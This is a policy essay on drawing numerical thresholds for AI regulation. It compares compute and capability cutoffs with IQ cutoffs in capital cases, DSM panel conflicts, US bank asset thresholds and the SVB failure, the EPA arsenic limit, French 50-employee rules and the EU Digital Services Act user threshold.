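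A fixed compute threshold drifts in a similar way as better methods increase what a given number of operations can achieve, but no publisher regularly resets it. The school records suggest that infrequent resets create their own problem, because many cases change category at once. California's AB 1 would be such a reset, lowering the threshold tenfold in one step.

Correcting for the drift by formula is also risky. Trudel, Winter and Kaufman cite recent research on the newest adult test, which found that the rise in scores had slowed from about 3 points a decade to 1.2. A court that subtracted three points from a score on a ten-year-old test would now subtract nearly two points too many. A formula for lowering compute thresholds would also need its assumed rate of progress checked.

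IQ is a relative measure because publishers reset the average. Flynn, for whom the effect is named, calculated that an American who scores 70 on today's norms would have been average in 1909. A person can fall below the IQ cutoff because other people's scores have risen, much as a model can drop below a frontier-relative AI threshold.

### A score of 71

In 2002 the Supreme Court barred the execution of people with intellectual disability but left the states to decide how to identify them. Florida required an IQ score of 70 or below before a prisoner could present any other evidence of disability. Freddie Lee Hall, who was on death row in Florida for murder, scored 71. His teachers had repeatedly identified him as intellectually disabled, but Florida's rule excluded that evidence because of his score.

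The Court rejected the rule by five votes to four, with Justice Anthony Kennedy writing that "intellectual disability is a condition, not a number." It did so because IQ tests have measurement error. The same person may get different scores on different days because of health, practice, the examiner's manner or lucky guesses. Test designers express this as a standard error, which is about 2.5 points for a typical IQ test. If someone scores 71, we can be 95% confident that their true score is between 66 and 76.

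On a test with a standard error of 2.5 points, a person whose true IQ is exactly 70 would score 71 or higher about 42% of the time, and 76 or higher only about 1.4% of the time. The ruling let prisoners with scores up to about 75 present other evidence, such as school records and testimony about how they coped with daily life, but it did not exempt all of them from execution. States that used a strict cut-off of 75 could keep it, since Hall had not challenged that rule.

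The decision in effect made the IQ score a first filter instead of a final test, and Heim and Koessler would use training compute the same way. Courts have to examine more people as a result, because about twice as many people score 75 or below as score 70 or below. The Court accepted the extra examinations because wrongly screening someone out could lead to an unlawful execution.

A similar margin for AI would extend below the threshold, since missing a dangerous model is the more serious error. The European Commission allows providers' compute estimates to be wrong by up to 30%. A model estimated at 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used 10^25, and a regulator could ask for test results from any model with an estimate between those two figures. Scores on capability tests need a margin too. On a test with 100 independent questions, a model that scores 80% has a standard error of about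 four percentage points, so a score of 78% is weak evidence that a model belongs below an 80% cut-off.

### Five scores and no formula

*Hall* didn't settle what to do when someone has several scores. The question returned in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hamm v. Smith* (2026). Joseph Clifton Smith, whom an Alabama court had sentenced to death for murder, had taken five IQ tests over several decades and scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. Applying different methods to those scores gives different answers:

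| Method | Result | 70 or below? |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 78 | No |
| Average | 74.6 | No |
| Median | 74 | No |
| Range on which all five tests agree, with margins of error | 72 to 75 | No |
| Bottom of the lowest score's margin of error | 69 | Yes |

The federal district judge used none of these as a formula. She called it a close case, considered Smith's schooling and everyday abilities as well, and found him intellectually disabled. Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the lower courts had relied on the mere possibility that all five scores were wrong. Repeated testing reduces random error, which supports his objection, but it doesn't correct a flaw that all the tests share.

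In May 2026 the Court dismissed the case without deciding how to combine scores. Justice Sonia Sotomayor explained that no expert at the trial had used any of the methods Alabama was now proposing. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes the question as unresolved, and the Petrie-Flom Center's *Intellectual Disability, Geography, and a Life or Death Decision* (2026) notes that the dismissal leaves it to the states.

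Anthropic has no formula for combining the results of its biology tests either, so a law based on capabilities would soon run into the same dispute. Part of that dispute should be easier to settle for AI, because a model's highest score is usually the one to worry about. Poor prompting can hide an ability, while luck alone rarely produces a working solution to a long task.

### Who writes the definitions

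Changing a diagnosis can be worth a great deal of money to a drug company. Cosgrove and colleagues (2006) found that 56% of the 170 panel members who wrote DSM-IV had at least one financial tie to the industry, including every member of the panels for mood disorders and for schizophrenia. Before work on DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association required members to disclose their ties and limited most industry income to $10,000 a year. Cosgrove and Krimsky (2012) found that 69% of the DSM-5 task force still had ties. A 2024 study by Cosgrove's group found that 55 of 92 American doctors who worked on the 2022 revision had received industry payments, totaling about $14 million.

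The manual's defenders reply that drug companies fund much of the research on mental illness, so a panel without any ties to them would lack many of the leading experts. They add that a tie doesn't prove bias. Cosgrove's studies counted ties and payments but did not trace any particular criterion to a company's wishes. One revision expanded the potential market for antidepressants by removing the exception for grief, but others reduced the number of people who qualified for a diagnosis of mania or autism.

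The worry about conflicts of interest applies more strongly to AI. A developer that writes its own capability threshold sells the product it applies to, whereas a psychiatrist who has accepted a speaking fee has only an indirect interest in where a diagnostic line falls. Disclosing the developer's conflict would do little, since everyone already knows about it. Someone else would have to write the threshold, or at least approve changes to it.

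### Where the comparison fails

Psychiatrists also have far more data. Kendler and Gardner could look for a break at five symptoms because they had data on about 2,000 women and an outcome common enough to count. In mid-2025 Epoch AI could name only two models above 10^26 FLOP, and no AI model has caused a catastrophe of the kind SB 53 describes, so nobody can plot catastrophic harm against training compute and look for a jump. Researchers could look for a jump in lesser outcomes, such as success at finding software flaws, if developers published compute totals for enough models.

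AI developers can also respond to a threshold in a way that patients cannot, by choosing a smaller training run before the model exists. Patients can exaggerate or hide symptoms, and a prisoner facing execution has a reason to do badly on an IQ test, but none of them can redesign their minds to fall on the other side of a line. If regulators followed *Hall* and began examining models at 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, a company that had planned to stop at 9 × 10^24 could stop at 7.6 × 10^24. A margin for error can correct for honest mistakes in measurement, but regulators would still need the power to designate a model that a developer had deliberately kept below that margin.

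## What happened when other regulators drew numerical lines?

Companies have responded to numerical thresholds in banking, labour law and online regulation by lobbying to raise them, staying just below them, or disputing how officials count. Before the American regulator set a limit on arsenic in drinking water, it published the costs and benefits of several possible limits.

### A banking threshold raised fivefold

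The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, put banks under stricter federal supervision once they had $50 billion in assets. Mid-sized banks complained that this treated them like the largest Wall Street banks. In 2015 Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, asked the Senate to raise the threshold and described his bank's activities as low-risk.

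Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion in 2018, the same fivefold increase that California's legislature later made to SB 53's revenue threshold. Congress let the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, decide which rules to keep for banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets. The Fed loosened many of them in 2019, an approach it calls tailoring.

Economic growth would have justified a much smaller increase. US GDP in current dollars grew by about 37% between 2010 and 2018, so a threshold indexed to GDP would have risen from $50 billion to about $69 billion. Shearman & Sterling's *The Regulatory Post Mortem Reports on Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank* notes that SVB tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It would therefore have passed the indexed threshold by 2020. The actual rules gave a bank that passed $100 billion time to adjust, and SVB's first stress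 test by the Fed was not due until 2024. The bank failed in March 2023 with about $209 billion in assets.

SVB had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 8 March it announced a $1.8 billion loss from selling some of them. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. The bank expected them to ask for another $100 billion on 10 March, and regulators closed it that day.

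In April, the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision. The review blamed Silicon Valley Bank's managers for failing to control their risks, and the Fed's own supervisors for underestimating the bank's weaknesses and doing too little about the ones they found. It also blamed tailoring. Stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient, according to the passage quoted in RegReport's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023).

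Others reject the last part. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* blames inflation and the Fed's interest rate rises instead of the 2018 law. Schroeder (2026), in *Fed's Bowman says new external review of Silicon Valley Bank failure underway*, reported that Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor, called the collapse "a failure of supervision and a failure of bank management". A critical letter to Bowman on the Senate Banking Committee's website replies that two official reviews, Barr's and one by the Fed's inspector general, had pointed to the 2019 rule.

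The best evidence against the looser rules is an estimate by Barr's team that, under the older liquidity rule, SVB would have been about 9% short of the easily sold assets it needed in December 2022 and about 17% short in February 2023. The bank would have had to act months before the run. But the Fed's stress tests at the time assumed that interest rates would fall in a crisis, so they would probably have failed to reveal SVB's main problem. And no ordinary liquidity rule prepares a bank to pay out $140 billion in two days. The higher threshold probably made SVB weaker and deprived supervisors of an early warning, but keeping the old one might not have saved the bank.

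Bowman commissioned another review in 2026, from Starling Trust Sciences. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* describes the earlier review as expedited and limited in scope. Starling's preliminary report found that Fed supervisors knew, or should have known, about key weaknesses at SVB, according to *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* (Times of Oman, 2026). But the report mainly assesses the conclusions of three earlier government reviews (Campbell, 2026, *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*), so it does little to settle the argument about the threshold. Appel (2026), in *The Fed should finally admit that deregulatory tailoring failed*, took the report as a reminder that decisions by the Fed's own board had made the failure possible.

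Neither vice chair was neutral. Barr, who took office after the 2019 rule, favoured tighter regulation, while Bowman voted for the rule and is now preparing to raise the thresholds again.

The current lines for banks are $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion. 证券时报's *美联储，酝酿大动作* (2026), a Chinese newspaper article relaying a Reuters report, says the Fed is considering raising the $700 billion line to about $1 trillion and the trigger for some of the Fed's requirements from $100 billion to about $150 billion. Banks say crossing $100 billion can cost them tens of millions of dollars a year. Only Congress can change some of the rules, such as stress tests for banks in the $100 billion tier. In February 2026, a House committee approved a bill to index the thresholds in the law, the *Tailoring and Indexing Enhanced Regulations Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025). Williams (2026), in *Sen.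 Britt to introduce GOP-led indexing bill*, reported a similar effort in the Senate in September.

The Fed had still not published its proposal on 1 December. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, the proposal would adjust the Fed's own fixed-dollar thresholds every five years. The *Letter to Prudential Regulators on Indexing* (2026) cites a 2019 promise by regulators to make periodic adjustments. The proposed increase is easier to defend than the 2018 increase because it roughly follows economic growth. *Bowman's GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%* calculates that full indexing since the last update would raise each threshold by 41.8%. A bank of SVB's size would still be above the new $150 billion threshold.

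AI thresholds face the same political pressure, but the case for indexing them upwards is weaker. A bank with $100 billion in assets becomes a smaller part of the economy as the economy grows, whereas later models trained with 10^25 FLOP are more capable than earlier ones trained with the same amount.

### Putting a price on the arsenic limit

Until 2001, American tap water could legally contain up to 50 parts per billion of arsenic. The US Public Health Service had set that limit in 1942, according to the Congressional Research Service (2001), and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had adopted it in 1975, before arsenic was classified as a carcinogen. In 1996 Congress ordered the agency to set a new limit.

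No amount of arsenic in drinking water is known to be safe, so EPA set its unenforceable health goal at zero. It considered 3 micrograms per liter the lowest limit that water systems could feasibly meet. The law normally required the enforceable limit to be as close to the goal as feasible, but Congress had given EPA a new power to relax a limit whose benefits did not justify its costs. In June 2000, EPA proposed a limit of 5 micrograms and asked for comments on 3, 10 and 20. EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* (2001), issued in January, set the limit at 10.

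The table gives EPA's yearly estimates for the four options, in millions of 1999 dollars. The last two columns compare each limit with the next looser one.

| Limit, in micrograms per litre | Cost | Benefit | Extra cost | Extra benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67 | 66–75 | – | – |
| 10 | 180 | 140–198 | 113 | 74–123 |
| 5 | 415 | 191–356 | 235 | 51–158 |
| 3 | 698 | 214–491 | 283 | 23–135 |

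EPA estimated that lowering the limit for arsenic in drinking water from 20 to 10 parts per billion would cost an extra $113 million a year, which was within the estimated range of the extra benefit. Lowering it further to 5 would cost another $235 million a year, well above the highest estimate of the extra benefit. A legislature faces the same comparison when it considers lowering a compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25, except that EPA had estimates of both costs and benefits.

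The benefits are mostly the value of lives saved. EPA expected a limit of 10 ppb to prevent 19 to 31 cases of bladder cancer and 19 to 25 cases of lung cancer a year, according to WaterWorld's *EPA releases 10 ppb final arsenic rule*. Between 21 and 30 of these cases would have been fatal. EPA valued each death avoided at $6.1 million and each non-fatal case avoided at about $600,000. That gives about $138 million at the low end (21 deaths and 17 non-fatal cases) and about $199 million at the high end (30 deaths and 26 non-fatal cases), very close to the totals in the table.

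This calculation leaves out other illnesses that arsenic may cause, such as heart disease and diabetes, because EPA could not put numbers on them. Someone who preferred a limit of 5 would have to believe that preventing more of these illnesses was worth at least another $77 million a year, the gap between $235 million and $158 million. People could reasonably disagree about that, and because EPA published its estimates, they could argue about it precisely.

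The averages also hid how much more households in small water systems would pay. EPA expected the new arsenic limit to cost households up to $327 a year in the smallest affected systems, but no more than $32 in systems serving over 10,000 people, because large systems spread the cost of treatment over more customers. Many utilities thought these estimates were far too low, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arsenic in Drinking Water*.

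EPA published the arsenic rule on 22 January 2001, two days after George W. Bush became president. On 20 March it announced that it would reassess the science and the costs. EPA's *Drinking Water Arsenic Rule History* records that it postponed the effective date to February 2002 and engaged three expert panels. In July, EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* reopened the choice between limits of 3, 5, 10 and 20. A National Research Council panel then concluded that the cancer risk was higher than EPA had estimated, which if anything supported a stricter limit. On 31 October EPA said it would not postpone the rule again. The limit stayed at 10, and water systems still had to meet it by January 2006.

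Because the rule gave the limit as 0.01 milligrams per litre, a water system could also round a result of 0.014 down to 0.01 and treat it as compliant, although it is 40% too high. EPA (2003) clarified the rule by writing the limit as 0.010. The European Commission reduces this problem for AI by asking providers to report training compute to two significant digits.

AI thresholds also impose fixed costs that weigh more on small organisations. Nobody has data linking training compute to deaths, as EPA had for arsenic and cancer, but a legislature could still publish the cost of a threshold and calculate how much harm it would have to prevent to justify that cost. For example, if lowering a threshold cost ten developers $2 million a year each, it would have to reduce the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by two percentage points to break even.

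### French firms with 49 employees

Many French labour laws apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. These laws have required firms to set up a works council, share profits with staff and follow a more demanding procedure for large layoffs. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and van Reenen, 2016) uses data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 to measure what these duties cost.

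Their method relies on the fact that the number of firms falls smoothly as size increases. Plotted with logarithmic scales on both axes, the numbers lie close to a straight line. Researchers can fit the line to firms well away from 50 employees and use it to predict how many firms there would be at each size without the threshold. A surplus just below 50 matched by a shortage above it, which economists call bunching, is evidence that firms are staying small to avoid the threshold.

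Suppose the line predicts 833 firms with 49 employees and 800 with 50, but the records show 1,200 and 420. That is 367 more firms than expected at 49 employees and 380 fewer at 50. The number of firms falls with size anyway, so without the prediction a researcher could not tell how much of the drop the law caused.

The size of the gap also indicates how much the duties cost. A firm that would otherwise have 52 employees loses little by stopping at 49, but one that would have 80 loses a lot of business, so it will stop there only if the duties are expensive. The number of firms at sizes above 50 also reflects the cost, because a firm that pays for each extra worker's share of the duties will hire somewhat fewer people even after crossing the line.

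Garicano and colleagues put these effects into a model in which better managers run larger firms. They found that the rules cost firms the same as a 2.3% tax on labour, which would be about €46,000 a year for a firm with 50 workers who each cost €40,000 a year. The loss to the economy was 3.4% of GDP in their main estimate and 0.9% if wages could fall freely. When wages can fall, workers keep their jobs but bear much of the cost through lower pay; otherwise, some people become unemployed.

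In an earlier version of the paper, Garicano and colleagues found that workers lost the most and large firms lost less, while small firms below the threshold benefited. These small firms avoided the duties and, where wages fell, could hire more cheaply.

The estimate of 3.4% may be too high. Other French researchers have found a much smaller cluster in payroll records than in the tax filings where firms report their own headcount. Some firms therefore seem to have understated their size instead of staying small. A firm that hides its fiftieth employee avoids the duties but still produces as much as a firm of 50, so the economy loses less than the cluster suggests.

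Banks may hold back in a similar way. 证券时报 reports that banks with between $50 billion and $700 billion in assets announced only 33 acquisitions of banks and savings institutions in the past decade, and it quotes a lawyer who expects banks to go ahead with postponed deals if thresholds rise. This is weaker evidence than the French data because there is no smooth line to predict how many mergers there would have been without the thresholds.

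France softened its threshold with a 2019 law. Many duties now apply only after a firm has stayed at or above the threshold for five years in a row, so a temporary hire no longer triggers them. A similar delay would make little sense for AI models, which developers usually replace within a year or two.

AI developers can stay below a threshold at least as easily as French employers, but regulators lack the thousands of accurate records needed to detect bunching just below it. Suppose developers release 30 models a year trained with between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. About three of them should fall between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25, but six or more would fall there by chance in roughly one year in fifteen. Public estimates of training compute can also be wrong by a factor of two, which would blur even a large cluster. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, whose pre-training used just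 under 10^25 FLOP, could be an example of bunching or a coincidence, and regulators can't tell which from a single model.

### Counting 45 million users

The EU's Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties, including yearly risk assessments and independent audits, on "very large" online platforms and search engines. A service qualifies when it averages 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. The extra duties begin only after the Commission designates the service.

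The threshold is loosely indexed to the EU's population. The Commission must adjust the figure of 45 million users if the population changes by at least 5% from its 2020 level of about 447 million, which would mean rising to roughly 470 million or falling to roughly 425 million. Neither has happened, so companies have had a stable number to plan around, and the disputes have been about who counts as a user.

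The best-known dispute involves Zalando, a German online fashion shop that sells its own stock and also lets other companies sell through its site. The Act covers only the second activity, because a shop selling its own goods isn't a platform for other people's content. The Commission counted all 83.3 million of Zalando's monthly users, according to eucrim, and designated the company in April 2023.

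Zalando argued that the right number of users was about 30 million. Slaughter and May's *Zalando loses its challenge against DSA VLOP designation* explains that the company based this estimate on the partner programme's share of the value of its sales. Sales value is a poor measure of users, because someone can look at a partner's products and then buy one of Zalando's own, or nothing.

The EU's General Court ruled against Zalando in September 2025 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal*, 2025). It agreed that Zalando was a platform only with respect to its partner programme. But Zalando couldn't separate the users who had seen partners' content from those who hadn't, so the Commission could count them all. The court also rejected the claims that the rules were too uncertain, treated companies unequally and were out of proportion to the risk.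 Zalando said it would appeal to the Court of Justice, according to the Law Society Gazette's *Court dismisses Zalando's EU challenge*.

Under the ruling, missing records count against the company that could have kept them. Regulators could do the same with training compute. Suppose a developer's chips performed 1.3 × 10^25 operations, and the developer says that 4 × 10^24 of them were experiments that the EU doesn't count. Without records to prove this, the Commission could count the full amount and treat the model as above 10^25. This would give developers a good reason to keep proper records.

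Technius, which runs the adult site Stripchat, also went to court. InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026) lists legal certainty, equal treatment and the right to be heard among the issues in the October 2026 judgment. The Commission had already ended Stripchat's designation in 2025 under a rule that removes a service from the category after a full year below the threshold, an automatic exit that the AI Act lacks.

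The two EU laws now overlap. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, according to Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*. OpenAI therefore has duties under one law because of how many people use ChatGPT, and can have duties under the other because of how much compute it used to train the underlying models.

Compute thresholds share the problem of deciding what counts with the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million EU users, but a threshold tied to the largest training run would be far less stable than one tied to the EU's population. The Act also requires all but the smallest platforms to publish their EU user numbers every six months, even if they are well below 45 million, so the Commission can see which services are approaching the threshold. Developers of AI models below 10^25 FLOP don't have to publish their training compute.
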